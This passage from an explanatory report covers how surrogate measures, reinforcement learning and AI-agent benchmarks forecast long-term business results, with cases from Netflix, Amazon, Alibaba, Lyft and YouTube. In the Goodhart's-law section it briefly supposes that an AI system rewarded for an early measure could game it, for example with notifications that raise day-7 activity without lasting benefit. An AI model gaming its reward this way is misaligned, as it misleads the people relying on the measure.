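Feedback delay weakens both studies. In 2010 nobody knew how much a company founded in 2006 would be selling after seven years, and in 2014 nobody knew how the startups of 2013 would turn out, so an investor using the software at the time would have had to train it on older companies. Lyonnet and Stern report that their software's accuracy held up with different training years, so the delay may matter less for their result.

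Investors have some skill at choosing startups. The Chicago fund considered 8,815 deals between 2015 and 2021, analysed 366 in depth and invested in 114. About 10% of the startups it considered later raised at least $10 million, compared with 15% of those it analysed and rejected and 32% of those it backed. The fund's support might have helped its companies, but Jang and Kaplan think selection explains more of the difference, because many of the rejected startups also found investors and the fund did not focus on giving advice.

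How well experts pick successful startups may depend on the industry. Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky (2020) studied more than 500 young ventures in a mentoring programme at MIT, where experienced entrepreneurs and investors rated short written summaries without meeting the founders. Their ratings helped to predict which ventures would bring a product to market in research-intensive fields such as medicine and energy, but not in those such as consumer websites and software. Experts may learn more from a written summary of a new medical device than from one of an app whose success depends on whether people like it.

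When investors misjudge startups, they seem to give too much weight to the founder. Lyonnet and Stern found that graduates of elite French schools were three times as likely to get venture capital as the schools' effect on success justified, and founders based in Paris were twice as likely. Davenport suggests that American investors make the same mistake, and the Chicago fund's team scores did not predict large later rounds. VCBench has a similar problem because it gives software almost no information except the founder's career.

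In Chicago Booth's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners*, Davenport blames pride for much of investors' reluctance to use algorithms. Investors with good returns have little reason to think they could do better, because they never see what their money would have earned in other companies.

### Funds that invest this way

No fund that picks startups with such software appears to have published audited returns showing that it works. Rebel Fund's *How Rebel Theorem 4.0 Achieves a 65%+ Back-tested IRR on YC Startups* advertises a yearly return of more than 65%, but that figure comes from a backtest. The fund also claims that 70% of its software's picks succeed, more than 2.5 times the Y Combinator average. That implies an average success rate of up to 28%, compared with 3.2% under Chen and colleagues' definition, so the fund must count far more modest results as success.

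Even an audited return would be weak evidence for many years, because venture results come slowly and depend mostly on luck. Jackson and Strebulaev (2026) also found in *Human Capital in Venture Capital* that 5% of American venture capitalists generate 90% of the profits, so a fund's result can depend on one or two companies.

Maxime Bonelli studied venture firms that had adopted AI to screen startups. Their success rates improved, but they moved money away from truly innovative companies, according to HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away Breakthroughs*. Lyonnet and Stern cite his finding that such firms are better at avoiding failures but less likely to pick the biggest winners. A score like F0.5 rewards roughly this pattern. Mazet Sonilhac, in *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, adds that software trained on past startups favours new ones that resemble them.

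A model that works for one investor might stop working if everyone used it. If its picks succeed 6% of the time and other startups 3%, with equally valuable successes, an investor who can buy shares in both at the same price doubles the expected payoff by following the model. Once every investor wants the same startups, their founders can ask twice the price, and the advantage disappears. Founders could also learn which signs the software uses and produce them, for example by asking friends to vote for their launch.

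If the label is a later funding round, the software could also seem to work when it does not, because a high ranking alone would help startups raise money. Its next version would learn mostly from companies that the previous version had approved. As with the hot stove effect, a kind of startup that the software wrongly rejected would rarely get the money to show that it could succeed.

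## Can an early measure stand in for a long-term result?

An investor who judges a startup by its next funding round is relying on a surrogate measure, an early result used in place of a later one. Online companies do something similar when they test a change for two weeks to estimate its effect over a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from large online platforms, whose tests typically last three days to three months. Statisticians have worked out when early results can replace later ones, and a few companies have checked the method against the eventual results.

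### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of the long-term result. The method requires two datasets. The historical dataset contains people's backgrounds, early measures and long-term results. The dataset from the new experiment contains people's backgrounds, their randomly assigned groups and their early measures, but the long-term results have not happened yet.

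The historical data supply the index:

index(s, x) = average long-term result of past people with early measures s and background x.

Researchers then calculate the index for everyone in the new experiment:

estimated long-term effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the control group.

Suppose a newspaper's past data imply that each extra article a subscriber reads per week is associated with $2 more revenue over three years, and renewing after the first month with $90 more. A new design raises reading by half an article a week and the renewal rate by one percentage point. The estimated gain in three-year revenue is 0.5 × $2 + 0.01 × $90 = $1.90 per subscriber.

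This works if two assumptions hold. The first, surrogacy, is that the decision affects the long-term result only through the early measures. The second, comparability, is that early measures predict long-term results in the new experiment as they did in the historical data. Athey and colleagues give the example of an advertiser who uses clicks to predict sales. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked were often interested in the product. A misleading advertisement may get more clicks from people who aren't interested, so the index would predict sales that don't happen. Adding a second early measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, would reduce the error.

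### Nine years of results from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In the late 1980s, researchers in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people employed each quarter by an average of 6.4 percentage points.

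Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. They used early employment, earnings and welfare receipt to predict employment over the full nine years. The table compares the index with the simplest alternative, assuming that the effect seen so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Effect so far (points) | Index estimate of nine-year effect (points) | Standard error of index (points) |
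|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 0.9 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the true nine-year effect, while the effect measured over those six quarters was almost double the nine-year effect. The programme's benefit faded, and the index allowed for this because it was based on data from the other counties on how well early jobs predict later ones.

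The index also gave a more precise estimate than waiting nine years. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, was 0.6 points at six quarters, against 1.2 for the nine-year comparison. The paper's abstract gives a smaller improvement of 35%. The index is more precise because it predicts later employment instead of measuring it, which leaves out years of job changes unrelated to the programme.

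That precision can mislead, because the standard error does not allow for the chance that the assumptions are false. After one quarter the index gave 1.1 points with a standard error of only 0.3, and that estimate was badly wrong. An official with six quarters of data would not have known that six were enough, because the estimate had risen every quarter. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a library of indices that have already matched long-term results, so that later studies of similar programmes know how long to wait.

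The hidden results also let them test the assumptions. Surrogacy failed after one quarter but held up reasonably well after six, when knowing whether a person was in the programme added almost no information about their later employment beyond their early record. Comparability failed even at six quarters. People in Riverside worked about one point less over the nine years than people elsewhere with similar early records. Such a gap does little harm if it is the same in both groups, because it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. If surrogacy is not assumed, the six-quarter data are consistent with any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so most of the index's accuracy depends on an assumption that nobody can check in advance.

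### When a discount misleads the index

Suppose a company charges $10 a month, and past customers who renewed after their first month made ten more payments on average, so each renewal is worth $100. The company tests a $5 discount on the first renewal payment, with 1,000 customers in each group. 600 customers renew in the control group and 700 in the discount group.

The index values the 100 extra renewals at $10,000. The discount costs $3,500 (700 × $5), so the predicted gain is $6,500. But the extra customers renewed only because of the price, and they leave after two payments on average. They bring in $2,000, so the company loses $1,500.

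Surrogacy fails here because renewals do not capture everything the discount changed. Before subtracting the cost of the discount, a renewal is worth $100 in the control group but about $89 in the discount group. If the company also counted who was still paying in the fourth month, it would detect most of the error, but it would have to wait longer.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (Yang, Eckles and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem at The Boston Globe, which wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount. Yang, Eckles and colleagues used six months of early data to see what subscribers did after an eight-week discount ended. Their early measures were revenue and the number of articles each subscriber read in each of 20 website sections.

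The first experiment, in 2018, covered about 45,000 subscribers, 806 of whom got the discount. The index implied that the newspaper should offer the discount to 21% of subscribers, which would raise three-year revenue by an average of $40 per subscriber (95% confidence interval $10 to $75). A second experiment, with about 95,000 subscribers and six different offers, implied a gain of $30. The best plan gave about a quarter of subscribers nothing, another quarter a thank-you email, and almost everyone else one of the two smallest discounts.

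Yang and colleagues estimate a total gain of $4 million to $5 million over three years, but this is mostly revenue predicted by the index, not revenue the newspaper had collected. They checked the first experiment against 18 months of actual revenue. A plan based on that revenue was not detectably better than one based on the index, and they could rule out large losses from using the index. Sigerson and colleagues caution that the comparison had little statistical power.

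### Ads that users learn to ignore

Early measures can also mislead because customers take time to change their habits. A search engine that shows more ads may earn more at first, but users who see many poor ones may learn to ignore ads altogether. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain how they measured this ad blindness at Google.

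Researchers showed one group of users a changed page for months while a control group saw the usual page, then showed both groups the same page. Any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked on ads had to come from what users had learned earlier. To get results sooner, the researchers also showed the changed page to a new random sample of users each day, for one day only. Comparing these users with those who had seen the page for months let the researchers measure learning while the experiment was still running.

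Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell to a new level, and the quality of the ads predicted the direction. Each study usually took about three months, so even Google had few data points and used simple models. Google changed its ad ranking to account for the long-term effect, and over two years it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for users and the business.

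Showing fewer ads can also reduce how much people use a search engine. Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a two-month experiment in which a search engine moved 17% of its most prominent ads to less visible places for some users. Those users did not seem more satisfied, and they gradually used the search engine less. The two findings are compatible if users value good ads and avoid pages full of bad ones.

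### Checking the index on hundreds of tests

One successful test could be luck, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, 2023) repeated the check on 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The tests compared 1,098 new versions of Netflix's recommendation software with the existing ones. The researchers used 14 days of data to predict the effect over 63 days.

The index and the 63-day results agreed about 95% of the time on whether a version had helped, harmed or made no clear difference. This is less impressive than it seems, because about 79% of versions had no clear effect after 63 days, so always predicting no clear effect would have been right 79% of the time. The paper also reports that the index showed no clear effect for 86.5% of versions. With those two shares, the index and the 63-day results could have agreed at most 92.5% of the time, which is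 below the reported 95%.

Launch decisions are a harder test of the index. Of the versions a company would have launched using it, 79% were clear successes at 63 days, and none did clear harm. These launches would have included 65% of all the clear successes. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the successes is acceptable because a company could make up for it by running about 53% more tests, and two-week tests leave room for up to four times as many. But 63 days is a short period for judging long-term results if a company wants customers to stay for years.

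A surrogate measure can look better than it is when a company chooses it by how well it would have done in past tests. Suppose a company tests ten versions that are all as good as the current one. By chance, the best of them will look about 1.5 standard errors better. A rule that picks such winners looks profitable when researchers judge it on the same data, an error known as the winner's curse. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that adding more past tests does not remove this error. They split each test's customers at random, picked the winner using one part and measured its effect on the other. Using this method on 123 past Netflix tests, they estimated that a new rule for choosing what to launch would have raised the total gain by 33%. Netflix adopted the rule.

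Chance can also make a useless early measure look good. If one group happens to contain keener customers, it will do better in the first week and keep more customers later. Across many tests, early and late effects will then be correlated even if none of the changes did anything. Splitting each test's customers in half and comparing the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other solves this too.

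Sigerson and colleagues' experts agreed that early and late effects rarely have opposite signs. They also thought the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the long-term measure itself, was hard to beat. Their agreement is useful but limited evidence, because few companies publish long-run results systematically. Companies also usually stop tests with very large early effects, so long-running tests are not typical.

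The experts preferred to learn the link between early and late results from past experiments rather than from customer records. People with more free time may watch more this week and also stay subscribed for longer, so estimates from records would overstate how much extra watching lengthens subscriptions. At the music service Pandora, a 21-month experiment showed that estimates from ordinary records were often wrong and sometimes had the wrong sign. Few companies have run enough long experiments to follow the experts' advice.

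Newer methods try to reduce these problems. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adapts the index to cases where something unmeasured affects both early and late results. *PROXIMA* (2026) scores how reliable an existing early measure is and looks for groups of customers for whom that measure fails. Both methods still require some long experiments, which Sigerson and colleagues consider the only way to validate an index.

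### When the measure becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose the clicks on an article depend equally on how useful it is and how sensational its headline is, and the two are unrelated. If an article gets 20 more clicks than average, about ten of them will be due to its usefulness and ten to its headline. If a website promotes the articles with the most clicks, writers will soon find that it is easier to make a headline more sensational than to make an article more useful. Extra clicks will then come mostly from headlines, and will no longer indicate usefulness as they did before.

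According to Sigerson and colleagues, Facebook removed some quality signals, including those that pushed down clickbait, from the ranking of posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube instead demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had overtaken the comparison group's after three months.

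An early measure can also stop predicting the long-term result once it becomes a target. One expert described a company that finds customers who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification every seventh day, which would raise activity on day 7 without making anyone more likely to stay. An AI system rewarded for an early measure might find such a trick on its own.

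### Decisions without a usable early measure

An index needs many past cases with known long-term results and a new decision that resembles them. Sigerson and colleagues warn that simple early measures can work badly for new products, radical changes to existing ones and purchases that customers rarely make. Many strategic decisions involve such situations and usually lack a control group.

Target had sales figures from Canada within weeks of opening its first stores there, but it had no large set of similar market entries it could use to predict profits five years later from those figures. Founders can run quick tests on customers, but a company cannot run a randomized trial of entering a country.

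Competition can also make an early measure a poor stand-in for the long-term result. A company that cuts its prices may gain customers in the first month, but rivals may match the cut in the sixth, and the first month's sales do not include the effect of that response. For acquisitions, the buyer's share price is an early measure, but it shows only what investors expect.

An early measure can move in the opposite direction from the long-term result. In the capability trap, cutting time for maintenance and training raises output at first but lowers it later. Having a second supplier also looks worse early on, because it lowers profit every year until the first supplier fails, which may never happen, so early results show only the cost.

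Companies can sometimes get an early measure for part of a strategic decision. If Target had opened ten Canadian stores first, it could have learned within months whether it could keep their shelves full. It would have learned much less about how Canadian rivals would respond to more than a hundred stores.

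## Does reinforcement learning work on long-term business results?

A surrogate index predicts the long-term effect of a single change. Reinforcement learning trains a system to make a series of decisions that together produce good results over time, which is harder. Large companies have used it to order stock, assign drivers and recommend videos. In the live tests they have published, it usually beat the older method, often by a small margin. Almost all of these tests involved decisions that a company makes thousands or millions of times, with results that arrive within hours or weeks.

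### How far ahead a system looks

At each step, the system observes a state (what it knows about the situation), takes an action and receives a reward. For a shop, the state might be its stock and recent sales, the action today's order, and the reward today's profit. Most systems learn to maximise the discounted return,

return = r₀ + g × r₁ + g² × r₂ + g³ × r₃ + …,

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and g is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. If every reward were 1, the sum would be 1/(1 − g), so engineers describe the system as looking about 1/(1 − g) steps ahead. That is 10 steps when g is 0.9 and 100 steps when g is 0.99. With g at 0.99, a reward 100 steps away still counts 37% as much as an immediate one, but a reward 500 steps away counts less than 1%.

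How far ahead a system looks in calendar time depends on how long each step lasts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a system that promotes new products on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. It uses daily steps and a discount factor of 0.5, so it looks about two days ahead. A Meta system that bids for advertising space uses one-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.9998, so it looks ahead 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days.

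Looking further ahead also adds noise. If each reward contains independent noise with variance v, the variance of the return is v/(1 − g²), which is 5.3v when g is 0.9 and 50v when g is 0.99. A decision that affects only the next day's profit would therefore take about ten times as many examples to evaluate when g is 0.99 as when it is 0.9.

### Learning from old records

An untrained system would make expensive mistakes with real customers, so companies often start with logs of what an earlier system did. To estimate how a new system would perform, researchers weight each record in the logs by the new system's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the old system's probability. Suppose the old system sent a notification half the time and the new one would send it 80% of the time. Each record where the old system sent the notification then counts 1.6 times, and each record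 where it didn't counts 0.4 times.

For a series of decisions, researchers multiply the weights of the individual steps together, as in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026). If each step's weight can reach 1.1, the product over a hundred steps can reach 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, so one unusual record can outweigh thousands of others.

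Dividing the number of records by the average squared weight gives a rough estimate of how much information remains after weighting. In the notification example, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36 with each step, so a million records of ten steps each hold about as much information as 46,000 records from the new system. With 20 steps, the equivalent is about 2,100 records, and with 50 steps it is less than one. Weighting also cannot recover the result of an action that the old system never took.

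Companies accept some error to avoid this problem. Rawat describes a 2019 YouTube system whose designers corrected for the current choice but ignored later ones, and capped the weight at about 20. That biases the estimates but makes them less noisy. When they raised the cap to about 150, viewers watched 0.52% less. Facebook first trained a new notification system entirely on its predecessor's logs, and the new system did no better in an A/B test. It improved as Facebook retrained it each day on the results of its own decisions.

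### Ordering stock

Inventory control avoids most of this difficulty. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) describes a system Amazon tested that decides each week how many units of each product to order. The system's state includes current stock, orders on the way, past demand, prices and upcoming holidays. The reward is revenue from sales minus the cost of the units ordered. Deliveries typically take two or three weeks, so the system has to plan at least that far ahead.

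A retailer's orders barely change what customers want, so engineers can replay past demand. If customers wanted 30 units last week, a shop with 20 in stock would have sold 20, and a shop with 40 would have sold 30 and had 10 left. Engineers can therefore use a single record of demand to work out the result of any order the shop could have placed. Madeka and colleagues turned two years of weekly records into a simulator to train a reinforcement learning system.

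Replay greatly reduces the data needed. A series of 20 yes-or-no decisions can be made in about a million ways, and a log contains only one of them. With replay, the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of ordering rules being compared. Under Madeka and colleagues' bound, which assumes that products are independent, judging a million rules at once takes less than five times as many products as judging one rule to the same accuracy.

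Sales records understate demand when a product is out of stock, so Madeka and colleagues first corrected them. They counted the people who viewed a product's page while it was out of stock and multiplied by the share of viewers who usually buy. If 200 people looked and 5% usually buy, they added 10 units. They treated prices as outside the retailer's control, since a retailer that matches its competitors' prices does not really choose its own.

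The simulator also assumed that suppliers always deliver the full order. Madeka and colleagues warn that this could make comparisons between rules misleading, because a rule that buys too much might do better in reality when deliveries fall short. *Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (2023) partly addresses this by modeling how orders arrive. Replay works less well for deciding where to keep stock. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives the example of a company that has always concentrated a product in New York, so its records don't show how it would serve customers with the stock spread across several warehouses.

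In the live test, Amazon randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the new system or the existing one for 26 weeks. The new system held about 12% less stock, plus or minus six points, with no detectable change in revenue. This is strong evidence, although the results of such trials can be biased when products share limited space, because a larger order for one leaves less room for another. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) finds that randomising both products and time periods can reduce this bias.

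Alibaba's system, described in *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), is the best-documented one in recent use. By October 2025 it was reordering all of the more than 100,000 products that Alibaba itself sells on its shopping site Tmall, across about 20 main warehouses. It replaced an earlier version, in use since 2020, that covered only some products and needed a separate model for each group of similar products. For each product and warehouse, the system typically places an order every four or seven days, and the goods arrive five or seven days later. Its reward falls for days when a product is out of stock and for stock that sits too long. Alibaba retrains it about every six weeks on the last 90 days of demand.

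Alibaba's engineers made the system order up to a target level of stock and count goods on the way, which most players of the beer game fail to do. It also scales each order to recent and forecast demand. Without these two rules, the same training method raised the share of days that products were out of stock by 10 percentage points and held stock about six days longer. A built-in rule also helped in Rawat's simulated chain of one retailer and one supplier. After 500 steps, a standard reinforcement learning method did worse than ordering the average demand, while a system that started with the right kind of rule came within about a fifth of the lowest possible cost.

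Alibaba's evidence that the system works is weaker than Amazon's. In a 2024 pilot, stock of the chosen products turned over 9.5 days faster relative to other products, but Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems, so regression to the mean probably explains part of the gain. After the main launch in April 2025, Xie and colleagues compared actual results with a simulation of the old system under the same conditions. Stock turned over one day faster for imported products and two days faster for domestic ones, and products ran out about as often. Alibaba estimates that this saves 13.3 million yuan (less than $2 million) a year in financing costs.

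### Why prices are harder

Replaying past sales records can't show how much profit a shop would have made at a price it never charged. Suppose a shop sold 100 units last week at $10 each and made $400 after paying $6 per unit. At $12, it might have sold 90 units and made $540, or 60 units and made $360. The records fit both possibilities because no customer saw the higher price. Records of past price changes can mislead too, because a shop that raises prices when demand is strong will see high prices and high sales together.

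A price also affects what rivals do next, and customers who get used to discounts may wait for the next one. According to Rawat, a company can forecast demand and then choose what to do if its actions do not affect the data. Otherwise, it must also learn how customers and rivals respond, which usually takes experiments.

### Matching drivers to riders

At the ride-hailing company Lyft, each match between a driver and a rider affects later matches because it moves the driver to a new place. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) treats each driver as making a series of choices. The state is the driver's location, the time, and how many riders and drivers are nearby. The action is to serve a particular request or stay idle, and the reward is what the driver earns from the trip.

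The system estimates how much a driver can expect to earn over the next few hours from each place and time. Leaving out discounting and cancellations, it then scores a trip as

value of trip = fare + expected earnings from the destination − expected earnings from here.

Suppose a driver can expect to earn $100 from the current location. A $20 trip to a quiet suburb, where the driver could expect another $70, scores −$10. A $15 trip to a busy district, where the driver could expect another $95, scores +$10. Every few seconds, Lyft chooses the set of matches with the highest total score.

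After each match, the system moves its estimate for the starting place a little towards the fare plus the estimate for the destination, so it can learn from one trip without waiting for the driver's shift to end. Reinforcement learning often deals with delay this way, but an error in the estimate for one place spreads to the estimates for places that lead there. Lyft used a fairly simple model for the estimates because it wanted staff to be able to understand such an important system.

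Azagirre and colleagues could not use an ordinary A/B test because the new system would move drivers to better places, which would also benefit riders who weren't assigned to it. Lyft instead switched the system on and off in each region for different blocks of hours. Conditions took two or three hours to settle after each switch, so each block had to last more than four hours. A month contains 720 one-hour blocks but only 144 five-hour ones, so even a delay of a few hours made the test much slower.

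While the new system was on, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, riders cancelled 3% less often, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year. The company introduced the system everywhere in 2021.

### Recommending videos and podcasts

YouTube's 2019 system chose from millions of videos. Its state was a summary of what a person had watched, and its reward was based on the next 4 to 10 hours of viewing. It was one of several systems that suggested videos, and a separate model selected which of the suggestions people saw.

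Its designers tested two changes one after the other. Weighting the logged choices nearly tripled suggestions of videos outside the historically most popular ones, but did not detectably change watch time. The second change accounted for the system suggesting many videos at once. If it draws 16 videos at random, one with a 4% chance on each draw already has a 48% chance of appearing, so making it nearly certain would waste places that other videos could fill. This change raised watch time by 0.85%. As Rawat points out, the published tests never removed the look-ahead, so they do not show that it contributed to the gain.

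YouTube also tested a method called SlateQ on its homepage. There are about 17 trillion ways to fill a page with 10 videos chosen from 100, far too many to learn the value of each one separately. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) solves this credit assignment problem by estimating a long-term value for each video. The method multiplies each video's value by the chance that the person picks it, then adds the results to get the page's value. It assumes that people pick at most one video from a page. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the state includes the person's history, the reward is immediate engagement, and the discount factor reflects the expected length of a session.

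Recommender systems can learn more easily from what people watch today than from whether they come back. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, explain that people return to the Chinese app Kuaishou after watching many videos, so it is hard to tell which videos brought them back. They report that their system improved retention in live tests and that Kuaishou launched it fully.

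Spotify seems to have worked with the longest time horizon. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) describes a podcast recommender that aims to increase listening over months, and reports substantial long-term gains in A/B tests. The recommender is built around a prediction of future listening, which serves much the same purpose as a surrogate index. Building knowledge of listening habits into that prediction reduced the data needed by a factor of up to 120,000 in offline experiments, compared with a general-purpose method.

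Only very large services can measure gains this small. *KuaiFormer* (2024) describes a Kuaishou recommender that does not use reinforcement learning. It treats a 0.1% rise in watch time as statistically significant in a one-week test on 10% of users. The app has 400 million users a day. If the standard deviation of people's watch time equals its average, a test needs 12.4 million users in each group to detect a 0.1% gain, according to the formula used earlier for Indian factory owners.

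Gains can be larger, as in a one-week test in 2021, when Taobao's system raised page views of new products by 8.7% and their sales by 18%. The system was meant to increase products' sales over their lifetimes, but a week is too short to show whether it did. Rawat notes that the design also included a price-like action, but in live use the system controlled only how highly products ranked.

### Whose long-term interest?

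A system rewarded for watch time or return visits gets the same reward whether someone enjoyed an evening of videos or wanted to stop and could not. Rewarding longer-term results solves part of the problem, because people eventually tire of clickbait, as the Facebook and YouTube tests described earlier suggest. But it could also make the system better at forming habits that people regret. The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

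Companies reply that they do not reward viewing time alone. In a 2021 blog post, Cristos Goodrow, then a vice president at YouTube, wrote that the company asks some viewers to rate videos and counts time as valuable only if they give four or five stars. YouTube then predicts how other viewers would have answered. Facebook's notification system lost reward for each message it sent, which discouraged it from sending too many. Companies can also argue that people who regret the time they spend on an app will leave.

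Surveys are a better measure than return visits, because people often return to things they wish they used less. But the company decides how much weight the ratings get, and outsiders cannot easily check this. Rawat notes that the published tests of YouTube's 2019 system reported no explicit checks on safety, quality or diversity.

### How far this is from strategy

| System | Repeated decision | How far ahead results count | Live comparison |
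|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2022 | Weekly order for each product | Weeks | Random groups of products |
| Alibaba, 2025 | Order every 4 or 7 days | About two weeks | Simulation of the old system |
| Lyft, 2021 | Matches every few seconds | Hours | System switched on and off |
| YouTube, 2019 | Videos to suggest | 4 to 10 hours | Random groups of users |
| Taobao, 2021 | Daily score for each new product | About two days | One-week A/B test |
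| Spotify, 2023 | Podcasts to suggest | Months | A/B tests |

Each company made a huge number of similar decisions, and all but Alibaba checked the results with a live experiment. Most rewards arrived within days or weeks. Spotify's took longer, but it has hundreds of millions of listeners to learn from. The method probably looks better in print than it is, because companies have little reason to publish failures. They also rarely announce when they retire a system, so some of the older ones may no longer be in use.

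The small number of strategic decisions is a much bigger obstacle to using reinforcement learning for strategy than the long time horizon. A company that decides once a year and looks ten years ahead needs a discount factor of only 0.9. But Amazon's trial covered 260,000 weekly orders in half a year, and an executive who makes ten strategic decisions a year would need 26,000 years to make as many.

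Strategic decisions also can't be replayed with a different choice, because no record shows how Target's rivals would have responded to a smaller entry into Canada. Engineers could build a simulator of those rivals, but a system trained in it would learn only what the engineers already believed about the rivals.

Keeping the shelves full is the part of Target's Canadian venture most like these successes. Even for this, Target would have struggled to use replay in its first year, because it had no record of what Canadians bought in its stores.

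## How well do AI agents run a company?

The systems that order Amazon's stock and match Lyft's drivers with riders each make one kind of decision. Someone who runs a company also has to choose what to sell, whom to sell it to and how much to spend before any money comes in. Researchers have begun to test AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to act over many steps, on all of these decisions. Most of these tests use simulated companies, as the beer game does.

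### A software startup for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts agents in charge of a fictional company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the agent's score is the cash the company holds after 500 simulated days. If the cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. Each simulated week, the agent can change prices, buy advertising, pay for product development, add computing capacity and negotiate with large customers. It acts by writing programs, and it can search the company's databases for sales and cancellations.

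The simulator creates customers in 26 groups. Each customer has a maximum price and a minimum acceptable quality that rises with the price, and the agent can't see either limit. Customers subscribe if the product is good enough for its price, and cancel at a later billing date if no plan is good enough any more. An agent that raises prices too far may therefore not find out for weeks. By then a rival may have raised customers' expectations or the economy may have weakened, so the cause of the cancellations is unclear.

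Spending also comes well before revenue. In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 and then grew to $12.6 million.

Each of the 16 models ran the company three times, and Fable's result was the highest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached $11.3 million in its best run and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $2.4 million. Nine other models lost between 63% and 97% of the starting money even in their best run, and the remaining four went bankrupt every time. Of the 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy.

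A fixed set of rules that used no language model beat them all with $15.8 million. Under these rules, the company keeps its prices fixed and sells to a single customer group. It spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to it. It does no market research and never negotiates.

The rules had two advantages over the models. First, Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of them with the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) as the models' runs and reported the best one, as if a founder could run the company 24 times in the same market and keep the best result. Second, the rules bought advertising through the channel that the simulator's own table lists as most effective, while the models had to work this out from sales records. Still, the rules show that a simple plan could make a lot of money in this market,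 and most models did not find such a plan.

The figures from each model's best run also overstate how well the models typically did. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, so its average is about $3.8 million if a bankrupt company counts as zero. Every run used the same seed, so a different sequence of events might have ranked the models differently.

When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished with more than $1 million, which suggests that long delays are not the only difficulty. But 50 days leaves little time for spending to pay off, and the models are hard to judge without knowing what a good policy could earn in that time. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better when the simulator had no competitor, so part of the difficulty is that the market keeps changing.

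### Dishonest clients and late loans

In *YC-Bench* (2026), by He, Jain and colleagues, an agent runs a startup for a simulated year, starting with $200,000 and earning money by accepting contracts. About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients. Once the agent accepts one, the simulator increases the work so much that the company will almost certainly miss the deadline, which costs it 35% of the fee. Dishonest clients offer good fees, so the agent can learn which clients to avoid only from its own failures.

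Three of the 12 models ended with more than $1 million on average, led by Claude Opus 4.6 with $1.27 million. Seven ended with less than they started with. Dishonest clients accounted for 47% of bankruptcies.

An agent can identify a dishonest client after a few failed contracts. Suppose 95% of contracts with dishonest clients fail, compared with 10% of contracts with honest ones, and 32% of contracts come from dishonest clients. One failure raises the probability that a client is dishonest from 32% to 82%, and a second raises it to 98%. But an agent that assigns the wrong staff will fail honest clients too, and He and colleagues found that this was common. Failures are then weaker evidence of dishonesty. If the agent fails honest clients half the time, two failures raise the probability only to 63%.

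*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as finance chief of a simulated lending business for 132 months. Each month the agent can close the books, ask investors or lenders for money, or do nothing. Closing the books is the only way to see the company's true position, but it uses up the month. Money arrives one to six months after a successful request. Only 16% of runs lasted all 132 months. A company with a 1.4% chance of running out of cash each month would have about the same chance of lasting that long. Larger models were not reliably better, and one with 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) did much better than one with 397 billion.

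### Do agents beat people or simple rules?

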